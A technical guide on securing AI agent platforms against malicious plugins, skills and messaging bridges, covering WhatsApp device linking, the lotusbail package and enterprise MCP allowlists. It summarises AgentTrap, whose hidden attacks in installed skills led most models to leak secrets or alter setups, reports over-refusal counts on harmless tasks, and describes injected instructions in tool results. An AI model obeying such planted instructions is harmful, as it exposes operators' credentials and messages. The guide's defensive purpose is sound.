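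Bundled plugins and verified official ones are exempt at every stage from setup to updates and repairs, but local copies are not. The exemption does not grant an official plugin OAuth, operating-system or runtime tool permissions, which are decided separately.

OpenClaw enforces some manifest declarations at run time. The tools that a plugin registers must match the list in its manifest. OpenClaw also rejects an installed plugin's undeclared tool policies before registration and ignores undeclared hooks for external logins. For example, if an update to the "tickets" plugin tries to register a new tool, `ticket_export`, without declaring it, the registration breaks the manifest contract. If the author does declare the tool, it appears in the manifest, where the operator can notice it.

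These checks compare a plugin's registrations with its manifest. Reading `creds.json` is not a registration, so OpenClaw has nothing to compare. One of the declarations covers plugins whose web routes call the Gateway's own control methods, and the documentation describes that gate as API hygiene, "not a sandbox against malicious native plugins". The manifest as a whole is not a sandbox against them either when the plugin runs in-process.

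According to OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests*, plugin code can also pause a tool call or one of its own operations until a user approves or denies it. This is useful in a legitimate plugin. For example, "Tickets" could request approval before closing fifty tickets at once. But the plugin's own code controls when requests are made, so a malicious version would leave them out. These requests are separate from OpenClaw's approvals for host commands and its tool allowlist, and don't replace either.

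In Hermes Agent, a runtime from Nous Research, plugins similarly declare which privileged parts of the host they want, and the user sees a single consent screen. The screen is most useful for spotting requests that make no sense. If a ticket plugin declares a trusted tool policy, for example, the team should ask why before accepting it. A short, reasonable list is much weaker evidence that a plugin is safe, because someone trying to steal data would write one too.

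### Ways to confine the code

Suppose the publisher of "tickets" turns malicious and releases a new version that tries to read the WhatsApp login, send stolen data to a server the publisher chooses, and misuse the ticket system's key. The table shows what each measure would do if the team used it alone.

| Measure | Read the WhatsApp login | Send data to the publisher's server | Misuse the ticket key |
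| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native plugin, no confinement | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Metadata-only bundle | Only by getting the agent to do it | Only by getting the agent to do it | Possible if the agent can use the key |
| Separate process, same account | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Container without access to `~/.openclaw` | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| WebAssembly sandbox with injected functions | Blocked | Blocked, unless an injected function allows it | Only through the functions provided |
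| Narrow ticket key | Possible | Possible | Limited to what the key allows |
| Outbound network limits on the Gateway's host | Possible | Blocked, except through permitted services | Possible |
| Separate Gateway under another account | Blocked | Possible | Possible |

**Bundles.** OpenClaw imports no runtime code from a compatible bundle. It uses only the bundle's metadata and content, which in current releases is mostly skills, and for that reason describes bundles as safer by default. A ticket bundle could teach the agent to use the ticket system's command-line client. It could not open a file itself, but it could include instructions for the agent to open one, and by default OpenClaw runs the agent's host commands without an approval prompt. Leaving `exec` off the tool allowlist prevents the agent from running those commands, but also from using the ticket client.

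**Processes and containers.** The team could rebuild "tickets" as a local MCP server, but this adds little protection if the server runs under the Gateway's account, with the same file access. A container (an environment with its own restricted view of files and processes) protects much better if it runs under another account and the team doesn't mount `~/.openclaw` in it. The server then holds only the ticket key. Its answers still reach the model as text, so a malicious server could put an instruction in a search result, and the agent might follow it using the e-mail tool.

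How much a container protects depends on what the team puts inside it. NemoClaw, one of the defences that Qu and colleagues assessed, runs the whole OpenClaw agent in a sandbox that uses Linux features to restrict files, system calls and network access. This can protect the rest of the machine from a bad plugin, but a plugin in the same sandbox as the Gateway, its credentials and "tickets" can still read the WhatsApp login. OpenClaw's own sandbox mode also protects less than it may seem to, because it confines the commands that the agent runs but leaves native plugin code in the Gateway process.

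WebAssembly is a compact code format that runs inside a host program and can't access files or the network unless the host provides functions for it. Designers can therefore give a plugin only the functions it needs. For example, TLSNotary's browser extension, which lets people prove facts from a website such as a follower count, runs its plugins in a JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly, with file and network access switched off. The extension gives plugins a small set of functions, three of which handle private data. Two read the requests and headers captured in a window that the plugin opened. The third, `prove()`, sends an authenticated request and passes the result to a verifier.

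Each TLSNotary plugin lists the requests it may make, with an exact host, a method, a path pattern and a verifier address. Before every call to `prove()`, the extension compares the request with that list and blocks the call if any part doesn't match. A plugin without a list cannot prove anything. The user sees the declared hosts and the source code before the plugin runs, and can choose to approve each call separately. TLSNotary's manifest therefore limits what a plugin can do, whereas OpenClaw's only describes what a plugin may register.

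A team that copies this design should expect two weaknesses. The extension needs permission to read and change data on all websites, so users must place in it the trust they no longer need to place in the plugins. The plugin's own code also decides which parts of the response to reveal, although TLSNotary lists selective disclosure as a safeguard. A malicious plugin would reveal too much within its approved request, and only a user who reads the approval screen closely would stop it.

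In the support team's case, the host could inject one function that sends requests to the ticket system and adds the key itself. "Tickets" would then have no access to the key or the WhatsApp login. IronClaw, another of the assessed defences, takes this approach. It runs untrusted tools in WebAssembly containers, limits them to permitted endpoints and keeps credentials on the host's side. Qu and colleagues still rate its tool integrity as partial. A WhatsApp plugin would be harder to confine this way than a ticket search, because it needs a lasting connection, a stored login and access to every message, and the host would have to supply most of these.

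**Narrow credentials.** If the ticket key can only read and comment on tickets in the support queue, no version of the "tickets" plugin can use it to delete the archive. The ticket system enforces this on its own servers, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls the whole Gateway. It doesn't protect the other credentials in the process, and the WhatsApp login can't be narrowed this way. Nous Research lets Hermes plugins call the language model through a function that uses the host's credentials, so plugins don't need their own keys. This hides the host's key only if the plugin can't read the host's memory and files.

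The team could limit its Gateway's outbound connections to WhatsApp, the model provider, the ticket system and the e-mail vendor. A plugin running in the Gateway process could then not send stolen data straight to its publisher, but it could still put the data in an e-mail or a WhatsApp message, because it shares the Gateway's permissions. A ticket server in its own container needs to reach only the ticket system, so limiting it to that connection would block both routes.

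**A separate Gateway.** OpenClaw recommends separate Gateways for people who don't trust one another and for each customer of a hosting service. They also suit trial plugins. The engineer who forgot "mail-logger" could have tried it on a test Gateway with a throwaway number and a fake ticket system. A separate Gateway suits "tickets" less well, because the support agent needs tickets and WhatsApp in the same conversation. If the team connected two Gateways to share that information, it would have built something close to the separate ticket server.

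This team would probably do best to run "tickets" as an MCP server in a container, with a key that has limited permissions and a network rule that allows connections only to the ticket system. A hostile update could then still damage tickets and send misleading text to the agent, but it could not take the WhatsApp login. The WhatsApp plugin would stay in the Gateway, so the team would have to rely on choosing it well. For its own persistent agents, OpenAI also combines trusted control services, a sandbox, automated review, agent identities and monitoring.

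### When an installed skill is malicious

A plugin's code runs without the model's approval, but a skill works mostly through the model, which could in principle detect a problem and stop. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models do this, using 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 harmless tasks. In each task, the user makes an ordinary request, such as editing a slide deck or drafting an e-mail, and the agent has an installed skill for it. Ten of the malicious tasks use real malicious or unsafe skills from ClawHub, and the other 81 use popular harmless skills to which Zhuang and colleagues added hidden attacks.

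The attacks look like part of the work. A helper script may produce the requested document and also read secrets, or a skill may add a recipient to an e-mail. The agents ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and stand-ins for outside servers. Zhuang and colleagues decided in advance what evidence would show that an attack had succeeded, so a run that merely looked suspicious did not count. They credited an agent with blocking an attack only if it had reached the attack and then refused, stopped or contained it.

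Each model was tested with a minimal set of tools, and most were tested again inside an agent product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The table gives the number of malicious tasks with each outcome. "Not reached" combines two of the benchmark's categories, one for runs in which the attack never triggered and one for runs that left no evidence of it.

| Model | Setup | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Not reached | Inconclusive |
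| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal tools | 73 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal tools | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
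| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |

Only Sonnet blocked attacks often. Most of the other models carried on with the workflow, and when fewer attacks succeeded against them, it was mainly because the attack never started. With minimal tools, GPT-5.4-mini blocked no attacks, and 43 succeeded against it. In Codex CLI, it got further into the skills, and 64 attacks succeeded.

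Sonnet resisted roughly the same share of attacks in Claude Code as it did with minimal tools. Excluding inconclusive runs and those that never reached the attack, attacks succeeded in 17 of 47 cases with minimal tools (about 36%) and 33 of 89 in Claude Code (about 37%). Zhuang and colleagues take the rise in blocked attacks from 30 to 56 as a sign that Claude Code brings out more active defence, but Sonnet also faced more attacks there. Successful attacks on Haiku rose from 27 to 72, but this change is hard to interpret because 56 of its 91 runs with minimal tools were inconclusive.

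The benchmark also covers OpenClaw, but Zhuang and colleagues warn that it was unstable with the two models they paired with it, and they do not treat those results as reliable. The published outcomes for each pairing also add up to 100, although there were only 91 malicious tasks. The results are therefore not usable as evidence for or against OpenClaw.

The models rarely refused harmless work. Sonnet was overcautious on 5 of the 50 harmless tasks with minimal tools and on none in Claude Code, and no other model was overcautious on any. The kind of caution that would protect the support team does not seem to make an agent much less useful.

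Zhuang and colleagues also gave Claude Code the standing instructions and memory of an invented solo developer. With Sonnet, blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52, but successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31. This is weak evidence for their view that a user's own environment changes the risk.

The attacks with the highest success rates altered configuration, damaged system integrity or abused MCP connections, all of which look like normal setup work. Agents did better against hidden text and obvious injected instructions, which are closer to what people usually mean by prompt injection. For the support team, a skill advertised as configuring the e-mail server therefore deserves more suspicion than one with strange wording.

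Before running any agents, Zhuang and colleagues checked whether scanners could find the 91 malicious skills. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, flagged none. The best scanner from earlier work flagged 50, along with 4 harmless skills. Their own reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini with a prompt written for this kind of attack, flagged 80, along with 2 harmless skills. That result probably overstates the reviewer's accuracy, since the people who wrote the prompt also built most of the attacks. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini found most of the attacks when its only task was to look for them, though as an agent it blocked no more than two in either setup.

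These figures do not estimate how often a skill from ClawHub will cause harm, because Zhuang and colleagues balanced the tasks across 16 kinds of damage instead of matching what occurs in the marketplace. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models tested, also judged the runs in which success depended on interpretation. The models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may resist better. But a team that replaces a plugin with a bundle to avoid running its code is relying on the model to refuse harmful instructions, and most of these models did not. Leaving `exec` off the tool allowlist and limiting the e-mail tool to known recipients would protect the team even when the model follows such instructions.

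## Community-built messaging bridges

Volunteers build bridges mostly because some messaging services have no interface that suits an agent. Apple, for example, has no general bot interface for iMessage. WhatsApp has an official interface for software, the Cloud API, which Meta hosts for businesses, but it differs from an ordinary account. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only devices controlled by the sender and the recipient can read the messages, and WhatsApp (2024) states in its encryption white paper that it does not consider chats with a business on the Cloud API to be end-to-end encrypted. The Cloud API also cannot join an end-to-end encrypted group, so it doesn't help someone who wants to add an agent to an existing group chat.

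The terms for AI products on this route have also been unsettled. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policy changes, reported in May 2026 that Meta had offered rival AI chatbots a month's free access to the business interface in the European Economic Area while negotiations over longer-term access continued.

Bridge developers have two main options. They can reimplement the protocol that the service's own app uses, as Baileys does for WhatsApp Web, or automate an app that is already logged in. BlueBubbles does the latter with a program that runs on a Mac signed in to iMessage and relays its messages. Either way, the bridge needs a real account and acts as the account's owner.

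### Linking a device, step by step

WhatsApp distinguishes the phone that registered the number, the primary device, from the companion devices that the phone has linked to the account. Each device has its own identity key, a long-term pair of keys whose private half stays on the device. Baileys logs in as "a second WhatsApp client", so WhatsApp treats the support team's Gateway as a companion device. When the team scanned the QR code, the following happened, according to WhatsApp's white paper:

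1. The bridge generated a temporary secret and showed a QR code containing the secret and its own public identity key. The secret never passes through WhatsApp's server.
2. The phone scanned the code, so both devices now had the secret.
3. The phone signed the bridge's public key with its own identity key. It also signed an updated list of the account's devices, which now included the bridge.
4. The phone sent all this to WhatsApp's server, along with a checksum that only a device with the secret can compute. The server stored the device list and forwarded the rest to the bridge.
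5. The bridge verified the checksum and the signature. It then signed the phone's public key in return and uploaded both signatures and its own public keys.
6. The phone encrypted a copy of the messages from recent chats and sent it to the bridge.

After this, the bridge no longer needs the phone to relay messages. In a one-to-one chat, the sender's app encrypts each message separately for every device on the sender's and recipient's lists (Meta, 2021). The bridge is one of those devices, so it gets its own copy of every message and decrypts it with its own keys. The encryption works as designed, but it cannot protect the chats from the bridge.

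WhatsApp also allows linking with an eight-character code. The new device generates a random code, the owner types it on the phone, and the two devices use it to agree on a secret. The signatures then follow as before. This code is unrelated to the pairing code that OpenClaw gives an unknown sender. Baileys supports both linking methods, but in July 2026 OpenClaw described its WhatsApp login as QR-only. An operator asked to type a code into the phone during an OpenClaw login therefore has good reason to stop.

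Other encrypted messengers link devices in a similar way. Signal's *A Synchronized Start for Linked Devices* describes how a new device receives shared keys, account information and a one-time token that lets it add itself to the account.

### A full session compared with a bot token

On services such as Slack and Telegram, an operator can register a bot and get a token for it. The service limits what the bot can do, and the bot has its own identity, whereas a linked device has the owner's.

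| | Bot token | Linked WhatsApp session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages appear to come from | The bot | The account's owner |
| Chats it can read | Those that users or administrators open to the bot | Every chat on the account, plus recent history |
| Who can limit it | The service and the operator | Nobody, because WhatsApp has no narrower kind of session |
| How to end it | Revoke the token | Log the device out of the account |

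OpenClaw's settings don't restrict what the WhatsApp session can access. If the support team lists the groups the agent may take part in, the Gateway still receives messages from the account's other groups. OpenClaw drops them before they reach the agent, which keeps them from the model, but code that handles messages earlier, such as Baileys or a malicious copy of it, can still read them.

A stolen session is also hard to notice because linking another device changes nothing on the owner's phone, whereas re-registering the phone number locks the owner out. In January 2026 the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, warned of a scheme that persuades people to approve a stranger's linking request. In March, Meta announced a warning for suspicious requests, but the warning depends on behavioural signals and does not appear for every request.

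WhatsApp allows up to four linked devices. Notebookcheck (2026), which checked the Android app in late August, found that the device list shows when each device was last active but not when it was linked. The owner must use WhatsApp on the phone at least once every 14 days to keep devices linked. This rule disconnects devices on abandoned accounts, but a team that opens the app regularly also keeps a stranger's linked device connected.

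The support team therefore needs to know which entries to expect. OpenClaw's WhatsApp plugin adds one. Turning on the plugin's experimental calling feature requires pairing a second device, because the feature cannot reuse the Baileys login. The calling session is stored separately from the main login, `creds.json`, and OpenClaw keeps a backup of the main login, `creds.json.bak`, beside the original. Protecting only `creds.json` would leave the calling session and the backup exposed.

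### The service's terms and the risk of losing the account

WhatsApp's terms for the European Region, effective 17 August 2026, forbid people to reverse engineer its services or use them in unauthorised ways (WhatsApp, 2026). They also forbid creating software or APIs that work substantially like WhatsApp and offering them to others without authorisation. That last rule seems aimed at people who publish a library like Baileys, but the ban on unauthorised use could cover an operator who only runs one.

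WhatsApp may suspend or end a user's access if it reasonably believes that the user has broken the terms, and someone whose account it disables may not open another without permission. When WhatsApp ends a contract over a breach, the terms normally require it to give a warning or a chance to fix the problem first. They make exceptions for special circumstances and suspicious conduct, so a team may get no notice.

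Chat SDK's *Baileys (WhatsApp)*, which documents another Baileys-based connector, warns that the connector may break when WhatsApp changes its internal protocols and that WhatsApp may suspend or ban numbers that use unofficial automation. OpenClaw calls its own WhatsApp channel "production-ready", which is a judgement about the code, not a promise from WhatsApp.

It is hard to say how likely a ban is. TechCentral reported in 2019 that WhatsApp had threatened legal action over automated or bulk messaging and said it was banning two million accounts a month. That figure covers every kind of misuse, and a spokesman linked it to efforts against bulk messaging. A bridge that answers a few colleagues probably attracts less attention than one that messages thousands of strangers, but WhatsApp's terms do not exempt it.

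The support team can limit the damage from a ban or a stolen session more easily than it can make either less likely. OpenClaw recommends a dedicated number, mainly because it makes sender lists and message routing clearer. With a dedicated number, the team would also lose only that channel in a ban, nobody would lose their personal chats, and a thief who copied the session would get only the conversations on that number.

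### The lotusbail package

In December 2025 Koi Security, which sells tools for detecting malicious software packages, reported that an npm package named lotusbail was stealing WhatsApp accounts. The package was presented as a fork (a modified copy) of Baileys, and it did send and receive WhatsApp messages. It was first uploaded in May 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). When Koi published its report, the package had over 56,000 downloads and was still available on npm.

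Baileys connects to WhatsApp's servers over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries data in both directions. Lotusbail wrapped this connection in the attacker's code, so all traffic passed through that code. When a developer logged in, lotusbail copied the login tokens and session keys. It then copied incoming and outgoing messages, along with the account's message history, contact lists with phone numbers, media files and documents. It encrypted all this before sending it to the attacker's server, which would prevent a network monitor from recognising the contents.

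Koi's Idan Dardikman told The Hacker News that the theft began once a developer had logged in and started exchanging messages, without any special function call. Blocking the package's installation scripts, a common precaution with npm, would therefore not have helped.

Lotusbail also contained a hard-coded pairing code. According to Koi, logging in through the package linked the attacker's device to the account along with the developer's own application. It is less clear how the attacker's device got the phone's approval. In WhatsApp's design, the new device chooses a random code and the owner types it on the phone, so a code fixed in advance would help an attacker only if somebody entered it. Perhaps developers typed it, thinking it belonged to their own application.

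Uninstalling lotusbail removed the attacker's code from the developer's machine but left the attacker's device linked to the WhatsApp account. That device has its own keys and its own entry in the device list on WhatsApp's server. Other people's apps use this list to decide which devices to encrypt for, so they keep sending the attacker a copy of each message until the owner logs the device out.

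Deleting the package does not cancel a login, so the copied session keys also keep working. WhatsApp advises users to stop using a device with compromised keys and remove it from the account. A victim would therefore need to log out the bridge's entry as well as the stranger's.

Restricting the Gateway's outbound connections would have blocked lotusbail's uploads to the attacker's server. But a linked device gets its messages directly from WhatsApp, so a firewall on the Gateway's host wouldn't block them.

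Koi argues that ordinary checks miss packages like lotusbail because static analysis finds working WhatsApp code and reputation systems find a high download count. It recommends watching what a package does when it runs. Koi sells that kind of analysis, and lotusbail defended against it with 27 traps that froze the program when they detected debugging tools. Still, the case supports the argument fairly well. A reviewer would not have had to find the server's address, which the attacker hid under four layers of obfuscation. A WhatsApp library doesn't need its own implementation of RSA encryption or code that freezes under a debugger, and either would be reason enough to reject it.

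The 56,000 downloads don't measure the number of victims, because npm counts every download, including repeat installations, automated builds and copies made by mirror sites, and the theft required someone to log in to WhatsApp through the package. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News gives a number of stolen accounts. The downloads average roughly 2,000 a week, but The Hacker News counted only 711 in the week before its article. The same article describes a separate group of malicious packages, on the .NET registry NuGet, whose publishers inflated their download counts to look trustworthy. There is no evidence that lotusbail's publisher did this.

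OpenClaw's WhatsApp plugin uses the real Baileys library, but another plugin could depend on a fork such as lotusbail. `plugins.allow` would not reveal this because it lists plugins, not the libraries they load.

### Honest plugins with faulty access checks

An ordinary programming mistake in a plugin can also let strangers reach the agent. Researchers reported several such mistakes in OpenClaw's optional channel plugins in early 2026.

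One flaw was in the plugin for Twitch, a live-streaming site with public chat. Twitch supports bots, so this plugin is not an unofficial bridge, but it also has to decide whose messages to accept. Its documentation described `allowFrom` as a hard allowlist of Twitch user ids. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw Twitch allowFrom is not enforced in optional plugin* (2026), the function that checked the list approved anyone on it but did not reject anyone else. Unlisted users went on to a check for roles such as moderator, which approved everyone if the operator had not required any roles.

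If an operator listed two trusted users but left the roles empty, anyone who could mention the bot in chat could still reach the agent. A test from a trusted account would have worked, so only a message from an unlisted account would have exposed the fault. The fault affected versions from 2026.1.29 until the fix in 2026.2.1.

The BlueBubbles plugin had a different problem, in how it checked that messages were genuine. BlueBubbles sends the Gateway an HTTP request, called a webhook, for each iMessage event. The operator can set a password so that the plugin accepts only requests from the real BlueBubbles server. But OSV's *OpenClaw has a webhook auth bypass* (2026) reports that the plugin also accepted any request from the local machine, even without the password.

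That shortcut is reasonable if only programs on the same machine can make requests that appear local. But many operators put a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and forwards them, in front of the Gateway. When the proxy runs on the same machine, every request it forwards appears to be local, so a stranger who could reach the proxy could inject message events without knowing the password. A strict sender allowlist would probably not have helped, because whoever writes a fake event can presumably also name an approved sender in it.

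The developers removed the shortcut in version 2026.2.12, so the plugin always required the configured password. In a follow-up, they made it refuse passwordless webhooks that arrive through a proxy. A second advisory for the same weakness, OSV's *OpenClaw BlueBubbles webhook auth bypass via loopback proxy trust* (2026), lists 2026.2.13 as the fixed version and also covers the separately published BlueBubbles package. The later version is the safer one for operators to go by. In March the developers removed a remaining passwordless fallback (GitLab advisory GHSA-5mx2-2mgw-x8rm, 2026).

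According to OSV's *GHSA-jwf4-8wf4-jf2m*, the BlueBubbles plugin let strangers through when an operator left `allowFrom` empty, even under the default pairing policy, because a function shared by several checks returned "allowed" whenever the list was empty. Since version 2026.2.22, that function rejects everyone when the list is empty. The developers also moved the decisions about messages and reactions into one shared function, so that later changes would apply to both. An empty `plugins.allow`, by contrast, still restricts nothing.

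Two further BlueBubbles advisories concern how the plugin checks senders against its allowlists. In version 2026.2.25, people whom the operator had approved only for direct messages could also pass the group allowlist, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw has a BlueBubbles group allowlist mismatch via DM pairing-store fallback* (2026). In the other, which GitLab lists as CVE-2026-53860, the plugin could match an allowlist entry against details of the conversation instead of a stable identifier for the sender, so someone able to influence those details could pass as an approved person.

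None of these flaws involved a malicious author, and approving the plugin was reasonable. The flaws have little in common technically, but an operator could have found some of them by sending a message from an account that should have been blocked. A careful team would repeat that test after each update, in both direct chats and groups.

### Two withdrawn malware records

Some plugins behave badly without hiding an attack or failing a check. OSV is a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, and two of its May 2026 records concern OpenClaw plugins. Amazon Inspector, Amazon's security-scanning service, supplied the findings for both records, which OSV later withdrew.

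MAL-2026-4386, published on 20 May, covers a plugin that manages logged-in sessions with AI services such as Claude and ChatGPT. The plugin sent a WhatsApp alert if it found expired sessions on first run, and again whenever a check that ran every 20 hours found a failed one. The alert listed which services the operator had set up and which needed a new login. It went to a fixed phone number belonging to the plugin's author, without the operator's knowledge, and no setting let operators send it to themselves instead.

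The plugin in MAL-2026-4782 was advertised as a way to write logs to a local file, but as soon as the Gateway registered it, it began uploading session transcripts to a server belonging to the author's employer. The transcripts contain prompts, the model's answers, and all tool inputs and outputs. On the support team's Gateway, that would have included every ticket the agent read. The upload was on by default, and the plugin's description did not mention it.

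OSV published this second record on the morning of 26 May and withdrew it that evening. It withdrew the first record 38 minutes later, which suggests somebody reviewed the two together, but OSV gives no reason for either withdrawal.

If "malicious" requires intent to harm, there is little evidence that either plugin was malicious. The phone number looks like one a developer wrote in for their own use and never turned into a setting. The log uploader could be an internal company tool that was published with its internal defaults. These are guesses, but both plugins left the destination in readable code, while lotusbail's author went to great lengths to hide where the data went.

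If malware is any plugin that sends private data to someone without the operator's knowledge, both plugins qualify. This definition is more useful to an operator, because a leaked transcript is equally exposed whatever the author intended. It also fits Qu and colleagues' standard of tool integrity, under which an undocumented upload is a failure regardless of motive. Maintainers of a public database have better reasons to consider intent, since listing a package as malware means accusing an identifiable publisher of something close to a crime. There seems to be no well-established intermediate category for packages that send data they shouldn't but whose authors may simply have been careless.

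The withdrawals don't show that anyone changed the code. A scanner that skips withdrawn records would not warn about either version. OpenClaw's maintainers would probably not treat the behaviour as a vulnerability, because the operator chose to install the plugin. The support team would have to check the code itself for fixed destinations. Limiting outbound connections would block the transcript upload but not the alerts, which travel over WhatsApp like the team's own messages.

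### A bridge with a documented security model

SimpleX Chat is an encrypted messenger that does not give its users permanent public identifiers. A community-built plugin connects it to OpenClaw through SimpleX's command-line client, and the plugin's documentation includes a short *Security Model* section.

The plugin applies its sender rules before passing anything to the agent. The operator sets one policy for direct messages (open, allowlist, pairing or disabled) and another for groups, each with its own list of senders. The documentation recommends starting with pairing for direct messages and an allowlist for groups, and keeping both lists short. It also advises operators to watch the logs for repeated authorisation failures, which could mean someone is probing the bridge.

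In managed mode, OpenClaw starts and controls the SimpleX client itself. In external mode, the operator runs the client separately, and OpenClaw only connects to it over a WebSocket. The documentation recommends external mode when process isolation is a strict requirement.

If the client runs under another operating-system account, the plugin cannot simply copy the SimpleX login files, as "tickets" could copy `creds.json`. But the plugin still runs inside the Gateway, and can presumably read and send messages through the connection while the client is running. Any other program that can reach the client's address might be able to do the same, so the operator has to restrict who can connect. External mode therefore makes it harder to steal the account permanently, but does less to prevent misuse while the bridge is connected.

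A page like this gives an operator specific claims to test, but it doesn't prove them, since the Twitch plugin's documentation also described a hard allowlist. It also leaves out details an operator would want, such as whether the plugin contacts any other server.

### Questions to ask of any bridge

- What login does the bridge hold, and what could someone do with a copy of it? If the service offers a bot token with limited permissions that covers the job, it is almost always the better choice.
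- Whose account is it, and what would the team lose if the service closed it tomorrow?
- Which library connects to the service, and is it the original project or a fork? If it is a fork, who maintains it, and why does it exist?
- How does the bridge verify that an incoming message really came from the service? A webhook without the right password should fail, even when it arrives through the team's own proxy.
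- What happens when the sender list is empty, and does the bridge match senders by an identifier that they can't change?
- Does the bridge send anything to anyone besides the messaging service, and can the operator choose who receives its alerts?
- Can the part that holds the login run outside the Gateway, under a different account?
- How many linked devices should the account show, and who on the team checks that the list still matches?

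## Organisation-wide allowlists for tool servers and plugin marketplaces

One operator sets the plugin allowlist on a single Gateway. In a company where every employee runs a coding agent on a laptop, each employee is an operator and can connect the agent to any tool server they like. Suppose the support team's company has 200 such employees, who use Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Amp. They want their agents to send mail through the MCP server that the support team already uses. The administrator wants to allow that server and a handful of others, and block the rest.

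Organisations usually enforce these allowlists through managed settings, a configuration that the agent runtime on each machine gives precedence over the user's own settings. The runtime can fetch this configuration over the network, or the company can install it on each laptop with mobile device management (MDM), the software IT departments use to configure employees' computers. Some products also support a private MCP registry, a catalogue of approved servers that the company hosts and the product checks before starting a server.

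A runtime that cannot get its policy can block the servers (fail closed) or let them run (fail open). Some runtimes do one or the other, depending on whether they still have an old copy of the policy. The table compares the methods as of November 2026 and draws on GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* and Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*.

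| Method | Where the policy is | What enforces it | What it matches | Can a user override it? | If the policy is unreachable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot managed settings | A GitHub repository, an MDM profile or a file on the laptop | Copilot's command-line client and desktop app, and the VS Code editor | Web address, launch command or name | No, but the company can let teams set their own lists | The client can use a cached copy, unless the company requires a fresh one |
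| Copilot private registry | A catalogue the company hosts, plus a setting on GitHub | The editor or command-line client | Name or id | Yes, by editing configuration files | VS Code keeps the last restriction it received, or applies none if it has none |
| Amp registry | A catalogue the company hosts, plus a workspace setting | ampcode.com for remote servers, the user's client for local ones | For local servers, the package name and type of registry | No, but the administrator can apply the check to named users only | The machine blocks every server it would start |
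| Claude Code allowlist | Anthropic's servers, an MDM profile or a file on the laptop | Claude Code | Web address, launch command or name | Yes, unless the administrator locks the list | Claude Code uses a cached copy, or runs without the policy if it has none |
| Claude Code `managed-mcp.json` | A file in a system directory on the laptop | Claude Code | Nothing: it loads the servers that the file defines | Users can only turn servers off | Not applicable, but users' own servers load if Claude Code doesn't find the file |

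### GitHub Copilot's two methods

The Copilot policy is a file, `copilot/managed-settings.json`, in an organisation's `.github-private` repository. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), the settings take effect once somebody commits them to the default branch. Anyone who can merge to that branch can therefore change what every employee's agent may connect to.

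GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (August 2026) introduced two keys for tool servers. `allowedMcpServers` lists the servers that may run, and `deniedMcpServers` blocks servers even if they are on the first list. If a company has several policy sources, such as the repository and a file on the laptop, a server must pass all of their allowlists, and a matching deny entry in any source blocks it. Adding another source can therefore only make the rules stricter.

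Omitting `allowedMcpServers` permits every server that no deny entry matches. An empty list blocks everything except Copilot's built-in servers. An empty `plugins.allow` in OpenClaw does the opposite, so an administrator who manages both products could easily permit plugins there while trying to block them.

Deny rules cannot block Copilot's own GitHub server. In cloud sessions, the lists do not apply to servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. GitHub suggests using a firewall to block the addresses those servers need.

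The private registry is the older method. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) compared the registry to a list of recommended vendors, which a separate policy makes mandatory. GitHub's *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry* lists the two policy options as "Allow all" and "Registry only". Uploading a registry restricts nothing if the policy is left on "Allow all".

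Even with "Registry only", the client matches servers only by name or id, and users can edit both in their configuration files. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* acknowledges this and says the method does not yet strictly prevent people from installing servers from outside the registry. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* calls the registry's enforcement weaker and describes the feature as a public preview that is "not prioritized for development".

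The registry is still useful as a catalogue alongside a managed allowlist, which does not help employees find the approved servers. Since version 1.145, VS Code has given the managed allowlist priority for the servers that the editor manages itself. The allowlist must permit these servers before they can run, but they do not need to be in the registry.

### Claude Code's overlapping controls

Claude Code uses the same two key names as Copilot, but combines the lists differently. By default it merges allowlists from every level, including the user's own settings file, so an employee can add a server to the company's list. To prevent this, the administrator also has to set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true. Users can still add to the denylist, but this only blocks servers for themselves.

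If the administrator turns on that lock but no managed source contains an allowlist, Claude Code loads every server that passes the denylist.

A company that delivers policy by more than one route can also disable its own allowlist by accident. Claude Code normally uses only the highest-ranked source that contains any policy, and it ranks settings from Anthropic's servers above those on the laptop. Suppose an administrator put an allowlist in a file on each laptop, and a colleague later used Anthropic's web console to set only a default model. Without the lock, Claude Code would then ignore the allowlist. With the lock, versions 2.1.273 and later take the allowlist from the highest-ranked source that has one. According to Anthropic, administrators can also set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"` to combine the sources.

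The strictest control is `managed-mcp.json`, which defines a fixed set of servers. Users cannot add others, even through a plugin. There are a few exceptions, such as servers the company supplies through another key, `managedMcpServers`. That key gives everyone certain remote servers without removing their own. It accepts only HTTPS addresses, not launch commands, so a mistake in it cannot start a program on employees' laptops.

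These rules also change between versions. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked the servers in `managed-mcp.json` against the allowlist if one existed. Since that version, it has skipped the check for most of them. Anthropic warns that if an administrator relied on the allowlist to block some of these servers, they will start loading after the upgrade without a prompt or notice. Deny entries still block servers after the upgrade.

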